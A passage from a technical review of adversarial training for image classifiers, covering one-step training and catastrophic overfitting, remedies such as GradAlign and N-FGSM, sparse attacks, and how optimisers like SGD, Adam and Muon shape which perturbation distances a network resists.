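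The original version of the benchmark allows a cleaner comparison because Kang and colleagues trained one architecture on ImageNet-100 and varied only the ℓ∞ budget. For each attack, they scored a network relative to networks trained against that attack, with 100 meaning equally robust. Raising the training budget from 4/255 to 16/255 increased the ℓ∞ score from 72.1 to 89.1 but reduced the average score on six other attacks from 42.3 to 37.5. Ranking these two networks by ℓ∞ robustness would therefore reverse their order by average robustness to the other attacks. The six include an ℓ1 attack, so not all of them lie outside the ℓp family.

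Networks trained on ℓp perturbations also do badly against some newer generative attacks. *AdvAD* (2025) reports that its attack, which builds the perturbation through a diffusion process, has an average success rate of 75.3% against adversarially trained models.

The ranking of models can depend on which attack of this kind the tester chooses. *StyleAT* (2026) tested face-recognition models against two attacks that edit a face's appearance. Adversarial training that did not include such edits raised robust accuracy by 12.9 points against one attack, DiffPrivate, but lowered it by up to 6 points against the other, BoundStyle.

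## Training with a one-step attack

Perceptual adversarial training runs Fast-LPA in its inner loop, although its developers consider that attack too weak for testing. Developers of ℓp defences also have to choose between a fast attack and a strong one, because the attack accounts for most of the computation in adversarial training. Seven-step PGD needs seven gradient computations per image, and the weight update needs one more. A one-step attack cuts the total from eight to two, but it can make the training fail completely.

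### What the weight update needs from the attack

Training against the worst permitted change requires the gradient of the worst-case loss with respect to the weights. By Danskin's theorem, one can compute this gradient by finding a perturbation that maximises the loss, holding it fixed, and differentiating the loss on the perturbed input. The worst perturbation usually shifts as the weights change, but the calculation does not have to account for this shift. The theorem applies only to true maximisers, and Liang and colleagues warn that a perturbation far from the maximum can give a misleading gradient.

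In their single-weight example from the first section, with the loss max(θx′, 0)², the worst-case loss is θ² and its gradient is 2θ. At θ = 1 the gradient is 2, and the optimiser gets the same value by holding the input at the maximiser x′ = 1. If the search stops at x′ = 0, the gradient is 0 and training stalls. If it stops at x′ = 0.5, the gradient is 0.5, so the weight moves in the right direction but too slowly.

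More steps do not help a search that starts from the original input, x′ = 0, because the loss has zero slope there. A random start helps about half the time, when it lands above 0. From any such point, one step of size 1, clipped to the permitted range, reaches the maximiser. Below 0 the loss is flat, so the search stays where it began.

### One step in place of many

The usual one-step attack is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, from the first section:

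> δ = ε · sign(∇L(x))

The one-step attack finds the exact maximum of the loss if the loss is linear across the permitted region. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on such perturbations in 2014, but attacks with several smaller steps later fooled these networks, and most researchers switched to PGD. In 2019, Shafahi and colleagues introduced "free" adversarial training, which reduces computation by using each gradient calculation to update both the perturbation and the weights.

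Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, made one-step training competitive by adding a random start. For each training image, their method does the following:

1. Draw every entry of δ at random between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient at x + δ and add α times its sign to δ.
3. Clip every entry of δ to between −ε and ε.
4. Update the weights on x + δ.

They trained CIFAR-10 networks with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and tested them with 50-step PGD from ten random starts. All the runs in the table used two general speed-ups: lower-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls.

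| Attack used in training | No attack | PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, no random start | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| FGSM, random start, α = 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| FGSM, random start, α = 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| FGSM, random start, α = 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| "Free" training | 78.38% | 46.18% | 20.9 |
| PGD, seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

In a like-for-like comparison, PGD training gave 4.6 points higher robust accuracy than one-step training with a random start, but took five to six times as long. Wong and colleagues claim that the two methods are equally effective. Their one-step robust accuracy of 46.06% matches the 45.80% that Mądry and colleagues published for PGD training, but the PGD figure came from a different architecture and a weaker test.

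Their evidence on MNIST is stronger. They used mixed-integer programming to compute exact robust accuracy for two small networks, so a weak test attack could not have inflated the result. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, robust accuracy was 96.8% with one-step training and 96.7% with PGD training.

### Catastrophic overfitting

The two zeros in the table are cases of what Wong and colleagues call catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy against PGD collapses, sometimes within a few weight updates, while accuracy against the one-step attack stays high or rises.

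Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded one such collapse in detail. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM, without a random start, at a budget of 8/255. For the first 22 or so passes through the data, FGSM was nearly as strong as PGD, and the average PGD loss was never more than 5% above the average FGSM loss. Around the 23rd pass, the test results changed abruptly:

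| | Before the collapse | After the collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

A developer who tested this network only with the attack used in training would have seen robust accuracy double. The network had learned a form of gradient masking that defeats a single large step but not several small ones.

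The collapse is easy to detect. Wong and colleagues ran five-step PGD on one batch of training images after each pass and stopped training when accuracy under this attack suddenly dropped. For FGSM without a random start, this produced a network with 38.86% accuracy under PGD, but its accuracy on unaltered images was 71.14%, 14 points lower than after full training.

### Why the single step stops working

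Gradient alignment, the last row of the table, measures how close the loss is to linear around an image. It is the cosine of the angle between the gradient at the image and the gradient at a random point within the budget, averaged over many images. A value of 1 means the gradients point the same way, so one step is enough. At 0.05 they are almost perpendicular, and the gradient at the image poorly predicts the loss at the edge of the budget.

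Suppose that the loss along the FGSM direction is 1 + 3t − 3.75t², where t is the fraction of the budget used. The slope at the start is 3, so linear extrapolation gives a loss of 4 at t = 1. The actual loss there is 0.25, which is below the loss of 1 at the original image. The maximum is 1.6, at t = 0.4, which small steps can find but the full step overshoots. Wong and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a collapsed network. PGD's perturbations tended to lie between the original image and the edge of the permitted region, whereas in a successfully trained network they lay mostly near the edge.

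Training with FGSM minimises the loss only at the FGSM point. Weight updates can lower that loss by making the network robust, or by curving the loss surface so that the full FGSM step ends at a point where the loss is low. In the second case, the FGSM point is no longer close to a maximiser, so the condition in Danskin's theorem fails and the updates do not train the network against the perturbations that still fool it.

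*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports early signs of this bending. Before the collapse, the one-step attack lowers the loss on a few training images instead of raising it. Penalising the changes on these images during training prevented the collapse, with reportedly negligible overhead.

One-step training works at first because a newly initialised network is close to linear around each image. In the ResNet-18, gradient alignment started at 0.85. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also produced a collapse in a network with a single layer of four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that greatly amplifies small random noise. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, about its value before the collapse. They could not trace the collapse to individual filters in deep networks.

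### What the random start does

Wong and colleagues suggested that a random start helps because it varies the perturbations. Plain FGSM changes every pixel by +ε or −ε, so the network never trains on smaller changes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation by training with ten-step PGD and setting every entry of the resulting perturbation to +ε or −ε. The network reached 50.64% robust accuracy, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so intermediate values are not necessary.

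This result also limits the explanation, described in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), that the collapse comes from training with perturbations of maximum size that do not follow the adversarial direction. Maximum size does no harm by itself if several steps have found the direction.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue instead that a random start merely shortens the perturbation, because clipping removes part of the step. A linear approximation of the loss is more accurate over a shorter distance. With α = 10/255, random-start perturbations have about the same average ℓ2 length as those from plain FGSM with a step of 7/255. They therefore trained with a 7/255 step and no randomness. With early stopping, robust accuracy was 45.35%, against 45.60% for the random start and 36.35% for the full 8/255 step. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast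 Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) likewise found no collapse with a step of 4/255.

Shortening the step only moves the problem to larger perturbation budgets. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, the random start raised the largest budget at which training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but robust accuracy was zero at 10/255.

### Remedies and their cost

Andriushchenko and Flammarion designed a penalty called GradAlign to keep the loss close to linear. During training it adds this term to the loss, where η is a random change within the budget and λ sets the strength:

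> λ · ( 1 − cos( ∇L(x), ∇L(x + η) ) )

Reducing the penalty requires differentiating a quantity that is already a gradient, which makes each weight update slow. GradAlign took about three times as long as plain FGSM. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without early stopping, averaged over five runs. The compute figures for the PGD methods are counts of gradient computations relative to FGSM.

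| Training | Cost | Budget 8/255 | Budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| FGSM, random start | about 1 | 45.10% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | about 3 | 47.58% | 28.88% |
| PGD, two steps | 1.5 | 48.43% | 9.92% |
| PGD, ten steps | 5.5 | 50.04% | 33.24% |

GradAlign prevented the collapse at both budgets, which is good evidence that non-linearity helps to cause it. The simultaneous drop in alignment and accuracy alone could not have shown this. But GradAlign is hard to recommend at 8/255, where two-step PGD was slightly more accurate with about half the computation. Its advantage appears at 16/255, where two-step PGD's accuracy had a standard deviation of 14 points, presumably because only some runs collapsed.

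Stronger noise is a remedy that takes less compute. Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, describe N-FGSM, a method by de Jorge and colleagues that amplifies the random start and leaves out the clipping. It needs no additional gradient, so it should take about as much compute as FGSM. On ImageNet at a budget of 6/255, N-FGSM reached 17.12% robust accuracy, compared with 16.49% for the clipped random start and 0.08% for plain FGSM.

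N-FGSM's success shows that the length of the perturbation alone does not determine whether training collapses. When the noise ranges from −ε to ε and the step is the full ε, the unclipped perturbation is on average about 15% longer than FGSM's, and larger noise makes it longer still. This is evidence against the view that random starts work by shortening the perturbation.

The ImageNet evidence is also inconsistent. At the same budget of 6/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found the reverse of the figures above. Training with the clipped random start collapsed after three passes, but training with plain FGSM did not. They lacked the compute to repeat their ImageNet runs, so either result may depend on the training schedule or on chance.

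### From ℓ2 to ℓ∞

FGSM belongs to the ℓ∞ distance, and the corresponding step for another distance has a different shape. Mehouachi and Jabari derive the single step for any ℓp distance with p of at least 2. For a gradient g,

> δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ) · ( |gᵢ| / ‖g‖_q )^(q−1), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

Suppose one pixel's gradient is a hundredth of another's. The ℓ2 step changes the first pixel a hundredth as much as the second, the ℓ4 step about a fifth as much, and the ℓ32 step 86% as much, while the ℓ∞ step changes both equally. High values of p therefore give weak and possibly unreliable gradient entries almost the same influence as strong ones.

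In the CIFAR-10 experiments, one-step ℓ∞ training collapsed at a budget of 8/255, while one-step ℓ2 training at 32/255 remained stable. One-step ℓp training with p of 32 or more delayed the collapse but did not reliably prevent it. Using p = 2 or 4 prevented the collapse but left only 20% to 40% accuracy under ℓ∞ PGD. The threshold varied between datasets, and on CIFAR-100 training collapsed at p = 16 and above.

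These comparisons change the size of the perturbation as well as its shape. An ℓ∞ change of 8/255 on every entry of a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, roughly 14 times the ℓ2 budget of 32/255. With the budget fixed at 8/255, lowering p from infinity to 4 also reduces the maximum ℓ2 length to about an eighth. Since smaller steps prevent collapse under ℓ∞ too, training at low p may be stable more because the perturbations are smaller than because of the norm itself. Training with different values of p at equal ℓ2 length would separate the two effects.

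Mehouachi and Jabari attribute the collapse to gradients concentrated on a few pixels. They measure concentration by the squared ratio of the gradient's ℓ1 norm to its ℓ2 norm, which gives an effective number of entries, as it does for perturbations. Dividing this number by the total number of entries and taking the square root gives the cosine of the angle between the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ steps. If a CIFAR-10 gradient has 768 effective entries out of 3,072, the cosine is 0.5 and the angle is 60 degrees. The effective number fell sharply when training collapsed, but this timing does not establish whether concentration caused the collapse or resulted from it.

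Their remedy chooses p separately for each image, with a lower p when the gradient is more concentrated, so that the angle is slightly smaller than it would be for FGSM. On ImageNet it reached 19.79% at 6/255, 2.7 points more than N-FGSM. In a separate benchmark, it needed only 1.02 times as much compute as FGSM and reached 49.62% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, within half a point of the best one-step methods. The version in that benchmark added a noisy start and a term that encourages consistent outputs, so the score does not isolate the effect of choosing p.

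### Sparse attacks

A different failure occurs under ℓ0, where the attack must choose which pixels to change. In *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) trained CIFAR-10 networks against a sparse version of PGD, using one or twenty attack steps. They compared ordinary adversarial training with TRADES, which also penalises differences between the network's outputs for the original and perturbed images. The table gives robust accuracy under Sparse-AutoAttack, a combination of strong ℓ0 attacks, at a sparsity level of 20.

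| Training | 1 step | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 0.0% | 36.2% |
| TRADES | 31.0% | 61.7% |

Zhong and colleagues scaled down the one-step perturbations to find out what the attack had missed. In an ℓ∞ collapse, the full step overshoots, so a smaller change in the same direction may fool the network. With sparse perturbations, smaller changes mostly failed too. One collapsed network classified 77.5% of unaltered images correctly and 90.4% of images with the full one-step perturbation. With the perturbation scaled to a fifth of its size, accuracy was still 69.1%, whereas Sparse-AutoAttack reduced it to zero. The one-step attack had chosen the wrong pixels, which rescaling could not correct. GradAlign and other remedies designed for ℓ∞ were ineffective or insufficient.

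Zhong and colleagues also argue that ℓ0 training is inherently less stable, because a tiny change in the weights can move the worst perturbation to entirely different pixels and make the weight gradient jump. Two ℓ0 perturbations that each change 360 entries by the full range, with no entries in common, are about 27 apart in ℓ2 distance, while two ℓ∞ perturbations within 8/255 are at most 3.5 apart. In their own one-step method, Zhong and colleagues smooth the loss by combining a TRADES-style penalty with soft labels, which give some probability to the wrong classes. They report that the method prevents the collapse and greatly narrows the gap to multi-step training.

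Zhong and colleagues attribute the collapse under ℓ1 to overfitting to sparse perturbations. Croce and Hein's failed training with SLIDE is consistent with this explanation. That training used ten steps per attack, so extra steps do not guarantee successful training.

### How strong the training attack needs to be

Once the inner attack is adequate, making it stronger may add little. At a budget of 8/255, going from two PGD steps to ten raised robust accuracy by only 1.6 points, from 48.43% to 50.04%, and required nearly four times as many gradient computations. The settings of a short attack can matter more than its length. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained with two-step PGD from a random start, increasing the step size from half the budget to the full budget raised robust accuracy from 45.06% to 48.07% with no extra computation.

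Wong and colleagues concluded that defenders do not need strong attacks during training. Their MNIST result supports this, as does Mądry and colleagues' finding that many PGD runs end at about the same loss. If most searches already come close to the maximum, a better solver could raise the loss only slightly. Liang and colleagues' solver is slow, so they do not propose using it for training.

The conclusion holds only where the attack is adequate, which depends on the distance and budget. Two steps were nearly enough under ℓ∞ at 8/255, but at 16/255 they left robust accuracy 23 points below the ten-step figure. Under ℓ0, going from one step to twenty added 36 points to ordinary adversarial training. Under ℓ1, with ten steps each, Croce and Hein got about ten points more from their APGD than from a version of SLIDE that had avoided the collapse.

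The choice of loss can matter as much as the number of steps. In the ℓ0 experiments, switching to TRADES added 31 points with one step and 25.5 points with twenty steps. TRADES normally changes both the loss the attack maximises and the one the weight optimiser minimises, so these results do not isolate the effect of the attack loss. A cleaner experiment would keep the TRADES weight update and vary only the attack loss.

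A better attack also does not prevent ordinary overfitting. When adversarial training runs for too long, robust accuracy on test images slowly declines, even without a collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw this decline with GradAlign, and Mehouachi and Jabari saw it with their adaptive method in runs of 200 passes. Neither method collapsed in runs of that length.

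## The weight optimiser and the distance it favours

The result of adversarial training depends on the weight optimiser as well as the attack. A large network can usually fit its training data in many ways, and these solutions may differ in robustness. If several reach the same loss, the weight optimiser determines which one training reaches. Researchers call an optimiser's tendency to reach one kind of solution its implicit bias.

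For linear classifiers, this bias has an exact link to the distances from the first section. For deep networks the evidence is messier.

### Steepest descent

A weight optimiser looks for a step v that lowers the loss f. Longer steps promise a larger reduction, so the optimiser needs some measure of length to hold them back. Steepest descent is a family of methods that differ only in this measure:

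> v = the step that minimises ∇f(w) · v + ½‖v‖²

The optimiser then multiplies the step by the learning rate. The steps take the same form as the steepest steps in Maini and colleagues' attack, but they change weights instead of pixels and lower the loss instead of raising it. With ℓ2 the method is gradient descent, which moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. With ℓ∞ it is sign descent, which moves every weight with a nonzero gradient by the same amount. With ℓ1 it is coordinate descent, which moves only the weight with the largest gradient.

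### Which distance each optimiser favours

Take a linear classifier with weights w and no offset, labels y of +1 or −1, and the loss exp(−y(w · x)). If w classifies every training example correctly, scaling it up lowers the loss towards zero. This is true for every direction of w that separates the two classes, so the loss alone does not determine the direction.

A theorem that Gunasekar and colleagues published in 2018 does settle it. From any starting point, and with small enough steps, steepest descent approaches the direction that solves

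> maximise over w: the smallest value of y(w · x) / ‖w‖ among the training examples

where ‖w‖ is the norm that measures the optimiser's steps. Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*, pointed out what this means for robustness. An example's radius is its score divided by the dual norm of the weights, so the theorem says that steepest descent maximises the smallest radius in the training set, under the distance whose dual norm is ‖w‖.

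For sign descent, ‖w‖ is the largest absolute weight. This is the dual norm for ℓ1 perturbations, so sign descent finds the classifier most robust to them. Coordinate descent keeps the sum of the absolute weights small and finds the classifier most robust to ℓ∞ perturbations. Gradient descent finds the classifier most robust to ℓ2 perturbations because the Euclidean length is its own dual.

This happens even with a single training example. Let x = (1/2, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6) with a positive label, and start with all weights at zero. The gradient always points along −x, so gradient descent moves the weights along x, sign descent raises all four equally, and coordinate descent raises only the first. Two of the resulting weight directions match those of classifiers B and A from the first section.

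| Weight optimiser | Direction of the weights | ℓ1 radius | ℓ2 radius | ℓ∞ radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign descent | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Gradient descent | (3, 1, 1, 1) | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| Coordinate descent | (2, 0, 0, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Each optimiser produces the most robust model under one distance, although none of the models was trained on adversarial examples. Faghri and colleagues confirmed the pattern on synthetic data in which each example had more entries than there were examples, and the gaps between optimisers grew as the number of entries rose.

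Even for linear classifiers, the guarantee describes only the direction the weights approach as training continues indefinitely, and it applies only to changes to the training examples, not to new ones.

### Adversarial training weakens the bias

Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024), in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, extended the theorem to adversarial training. For a linear classifier the worst perturbation has a formula, so the loss on a perturbed example is

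> exp( −y(w · x) + ε‖w‖_* )

with ‖w‖_* the dual norm for the distance that the attack uses. They assume that some linear classifier withstands the budget ε on every training example, and that the optimiser takes infinitesimally small steps. Steepest descent then approaches the direction of the weights that solve

> minimise ‖w‖ + λ‖w‖_*, subject to y(w · x) ≥ 1 for every training example

The first term comes from the optimiser and the second from the attack. The multiplier λ grows with the perturbation budget ε, so the optimiser has less influence at larger budgets. At the largest budget that any linear classifier can withstand, every optimiser reaches the same solution.

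In the one-example case with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, gradient descent ends at (6, 1, 1, 1) instead of (3, 1, 1, 1), and its ℓ∞ radius rises from 0.33 to 0.39. Sign descent still ends at (1, 1, 1, 1). Once the budget exceeds 1/6, the attacker can reverse the signs of the example's last three entries, so any weight on them does harm. All three optimisers then end at (2, 0, 0, 0), with a radius of 0.5.

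### When the bias does not suit the data

Tsilivis and colleagues show that the best optimiser for resisting ℓ∞ attacks on new examples also depends on the data, so coordinate descent is not always the right choice. They compared upper bounds on the error under ℓ∞ attack for solutions with small ℓ1 norm, which coordinate descent favours, and solutions with small ℓ2 norm, which gradient descent favours.

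| True weights | Inputs | Solution with the better bound |
|---|---|---|
| Few nonzero | Dense | Small ℓ1 norm, at any budget |
| Few nonzero | Few nonzero | About equal at small budgets, small ℓ1 norm at larger ones |
| Dense | Few nonzero | Small ℓ2 norm, at any budget |
| Dense | Dense | About equal |

Each of these bounds contains a term proportional to the attack budget ε. For the ℓ1 solution, the term is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the true weights. For the ℓ2 solution, it is ε√d times their Euclidean length, where d is the number of weights. If four of 512 true weights are 1 and the rest are 0, the terms are 4ε and about 45ε. The term disappears when there is no attack, so a poor match between optimiser and data can do little damage in ordinary training but a lot in adversarial training.

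Their simulations supported this point. On data with dense weights and dense inputs, gradient descent and coordinate descent generalised about equally well in ordinary training. In adversarial training with few examples, the gap between training and test accuracy under attack was more than 20 percentage points larger for gradient descent, although the bounds had predicted little difference. However, gradient descent did at least as well as coordinate descent when the true weights were dense and the inputs very sparse.

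### The architecture changes the favoured distance

Gradient descent does not favour ℓ2 robustness for every model that is linear in its input. Tsilivis and colleagues wrote each weight as a difference of two squares, u² − v², and ran gradient descent on u and v. This model can represent the same classifiers as an ordinary linear model. But a small Euclidean length for u and v means a small sum of absolute weights, so gradient descent behaves like coordinate descent and favours ℓ∞ robustness.

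Convolution also affects which perturbations a trained network resists. Faghri and colleagues show that in a two-layer linear convolutional network, gradient descent favours robustness to perturbations whose frequency components are each limited in size, which is a different constraint from any ℓp budget.

Unsurprisingly, then, the ranking of optimisers varies among real networks. Tsilivis and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer to tell handwritten twos from sevens, using sign descent or gradient descent. Without an attack, the two optimisers gave about the same accuracy on new images. With adversarial training at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, both reached 100% robust accuracy on the training set, but sign descent was 4.11 points better on the test set, averaged over three runs. This is, if anything, the opposite of what the linear rule suggests, because sign descent favours ℓ1 and was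 the weakest of the three optimisers under ℓ∞ in the one-example case.

Gradient descent performed better with convolutional networks on all ten digits, and its lead grew as the training set shrank or the budget rose. As in the linear theory, the optimiser matters more when the robust problem is harder, but the theory's ranking of the optimisers does not carry over.

### SGD and adaptive optimisers

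Few people train networks with coordinate descent. Most use either stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is gradient descent on small batches, or an adaptive method such as Adam, RMSprop or Adagrad, which divides each weight's step by a measure of the size of its past gradients. If Adam and RMSprop kept no memory of past gradients, they would divide each gradient entry by its own absolute value, leaving only the sign. Under the linear theory, SGD should therefore favour ℓ2 and the adaptive methods ℓ1.

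*Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (Khoury, 2020) analyses a linear regression problem with one feature equal to the label, two constant features, and several features unique to each training example. The adaptive solution gives equal weight, up to sign, to every feature that appears in training. With 100 training examples in each class, its ℓ∞ radius on a correctly classified new example is about 0.005, compared with about 0.25 for SGD. Its ℓ2 radius also shrinks towards zero as the training set grows, while SGD's approaches 1.

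By the dual-norm rule, a small largest weight protects against ℓ1 changes, not ℓ∞ changes. Khoury found it surprising that the adaptive solution, whose largest weight is small, resists ℓ∞ changes so badly. Its ℓ1 radius is 3, compared with about 1 for SGD. This is not a reason to prefer the adaptive solution, because it labels every new example positive and the radius covers only the examples for which that label is correct.

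Khoury also proved that ℓ2 adversarial training removes the difference between optimisers in linear regression. At all but one perturbation budget, the adversarial loss has a single minimum, which any reasonable optimiser finds. The separable classifiers above differ because their loss can approach zero in many directions, even under attack. A regression cannot fit perturbed examples perfectly unless its predictions do not depend on the input, so its loss has a definite minimum.

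Khoury trained 190 networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with five optimisers, using 150 of them to choose the learning rate and momentum. The other 40 were for the final results, with one network for each combination of dataset, distance, optimiser and type of training. The score is the average robust accuracy over a range of budgets, from 0 to 1. The table compares the better of SGD with and without momentum to the best of Adam, RMSprop and Adagrad.

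| Dataset and training | ℓ∞, SGD | ℓ∞, adaptive | ℓ2, SGD | ℓ2, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| MNIST, adversarial | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

SGD led or tied in six of the eight comparisons, mostly by small margins. The gap can be much larger at a single budget. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the adversarially trained network had 45% robust accuracy with SGD and momentum and 34% with RMSprop. These are single runs, so the differences of 0.02 may be due to chance, but the 11-point gap is hard to explain that way.

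Later work found a clearer gap between optimisers in ordinary training. *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods* (Ma, Pan and Farahmand, 2023) compared SGD, Adam and RMSprop on seven datasets, with three runs each. All three gave similar accuracy on unaltered data, but the networks trained with SGD were consistently the most robust to random noise, ℓ2 attacks and ℓ∞ attacks.

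Their explanation concerns information that a classifier doesn't need. When they removed more than half of the frequency components from the training images, accuracy on the original test images hardly fell. Training therefore does little to constrain how a network responds to those frequencies. When they added noise to the test images one frequency band at a time, noise in the lowest band harmed all the networks about equally, while noise in higher bands did more harm to those trained with Adam or RMSprop.

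In a linear model of this situation, gradient descent never changes the weights on frequencies absent from the data, but sign descent can, because taking the sign of each pixel's gradient mixes the frequencies. The extra weights have no effect on ordinary images but make the weight vector longer, which reduces the ℓ2 radius. Ma and colleagues also found smaller Lipschitz constants in the SGD networks, meaning tighter limits on how much the output can change for a given change in the input.

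This fits the linear prediction for ℓ2. The main comparison does not include an ℓ1 attack, the only case where the theory predicts an advantage for sign-like methods.

### Muon

Muon, a newer optimiser that has done well in training large language models, treats each layer's weights as a matrix. It replaces the running average of the gradients with the nearest matrix whose singular values all equal 1. A singular value measures how strongly a matrix stretches inputs in one direction. If the averaged gradient has 3 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, SGD's step is 30 times as large in the first direction as in the second, whereas Muon's step is the same size in both.

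A linear classifier with two classes has a single row of weights. A one-row matrix has one singular value, its Euclidean length, so Muon only rescales the averaged gradient to length 1. The linear theory would therefore predict that Muon, like gradient descent, favours ℓ2 distance.

*When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares Muon with SGD and AdamW, a version of Adam that shrinks the weights slightly at each step. The table gives CIFAR-10 results for three of the paper's five networks after ℓ∞ adversarial training at 8/255. WRN-34-20 is a large convolutional network, and ViT-B is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

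| Network | Optimiser | No attack | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | SGD | 78.60% | 45.81% | 58.20% | 8.05% |
| | AdamW | 65.18% | 39.64% | 47.76% | 10.07% |
| | Muon | 78.04% | 43.86% | 58.58% | 10.16% |
| WRN-34-20 | SGD | 75.98% | 41.12% | 55.09% | 8.30% |
| | AdamW | 73.37% | 42.59% | 48.31% | 2.48% |
| | Muon | 82.13% | 46.58% | 57.98% | 5.30% |
| ViT-B | SGD | 64.65% | 30.97% | 50.42% | 32.59% |
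| | AdamW | 17.93% | 12.12% | 11.60% | 4.48% |
| | Muon | 60.66% | 30.36% | 47.20% | 28.00% |

The linear theory predicts little of this. AdamW, the optimiser most similar to sign descent, should do best under ℓ1, but it came last on WRN-34-20 and ViT-B. Muon's lead over SGD on WRN-34-20 was larger under ℓ∞ than under ℓ2. This mismatch doesn't refute the theorems, because they describe the end of unlimited training, while these figures come from the checkpoint with the best ℓ∞ accuracy during 100 passes through the data. But it does mean that a developer cannot use the theorems to pick an optimiser.

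The ranking also changes with the network. Under ℓ∞, Muon gave more robustness than SGD on WRN-34-20, less on PreActResNet-18, and about the same on ViT-B. On ImageNet, after training on both ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks, union accuracy over ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ was 20.17% for SGD, 16.21% for Muon and 2.49% for AdamW.

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which shifts the weights in a direction that increases the loss before computing each update, did better than Muon in several tests. On WRN-34-10, a narrower network than WRN-34-20, training on ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks gave a union accuracy of 40.64% with SAM, 37.89% with Muon and 37.74% with SGD. SAM took 12% longer than Muon in the one setting where Yan and colleagues compare their times.

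Muon could also fail late in training. On WRN-34-20, again with both attacks, ℓ1 accuracy fell from 47.68% at the best checkpoint to 11.10% at the last. Yan and colleagues call this robust overfitting, but it looks more like the sudden ℓ1 collapses described earlier than a gradual decline, because ℓ2 accuracy rose slightly over the same period and ℓ∞ accuracy fell by only two points.

Yan and colleagues attribute Muon's stability to a ceiling on the weights. Each step has a largest singular value of about 1, and weight decay multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ here is the decay strength. The largest singular value of a layer therefore cannot exceed the larger of its starting value and about 1/λ. With their setting of λ = 0.0005, this ceiling is 2,000 per layer, and a bound for the whole network is the product of the ceilings of all its layers. That bound is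 far too loose to explain a difference of a few points, and they say it is not a tight guarantee of robustness.

### Learning rate and weight decay

Some of these gaps may reflect poor settings rather than the optimiser. ViT-B with AdamW classified only 17.93% of unaltered images correctly, where guessing gives 10%. That network had barely learned the task, so its robust accuracy can't show which distance AdamW favours. Yan and colleagues lowered AdamW's learning rate and raised its weight decay for ViT-L, a larger transformer, but training still largely failed. They describe the ImageNet results as a pilot and suspect that Muon needs more careful tuning at that scale.

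Tuning the learning rate does not clearly remove the gap between SGD and adaptive methods. Ma and colleagues tried a wide range of rates and still found SGD more robust, but they kept the model with the best ordinary accuracy. Khoury kept the most robust model, and in ordinary training the adaptive methods were more robust in two of the four comparisons. This suggests that part of the gap comes from how the settings are chosen, although the two studies differ in other ways. In adversarial training, the 11-point gap on CIFAR-10 remained after tuning, but Khoury could try only about three settings for each combination of dataset, distance and optimiser.

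In theory, weight decay could make the optimiser irrelevant. Faghri and colleagues show that for separable data, fully minimising the loss plus a tiny ℓ2 penalty gives the classifier most robust to ℓ2 changes. If the minimum is unique, sign descent and coordinate descent must reach it too. A tiny ℓ1 or ℓ∞ penalty likewise gives the classifier that coordinate descent or sign descent, respectively, would reach without a penalty.

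AdamW and Muon apply weight decay by shrinking the weights directly instead of adding a penalty to the loss. If sign descent did the same, each weight would move by η per step and shrink by a factor of 1 − ηλ, so no weight could settle above 1/λ in magnitude. This limits the largest weight, which sign descent already keeps small. This form of weight decay may therefore reinforce an optimiser's bias, whereas an ℓ2 penalty would replace it.

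A fair comparison would give every optimiser the same number of trials over learning rate and weight decay, use both an ℓ2 penalty and direct shrinking of the weights, and test the most robust network from each under ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. If the optimisers produced similar robustness with the ℓ2 penalty but not with direct shrinking, the linear account would have some predictive value for deep networks.

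## Language models: continuous and discrete perturbations

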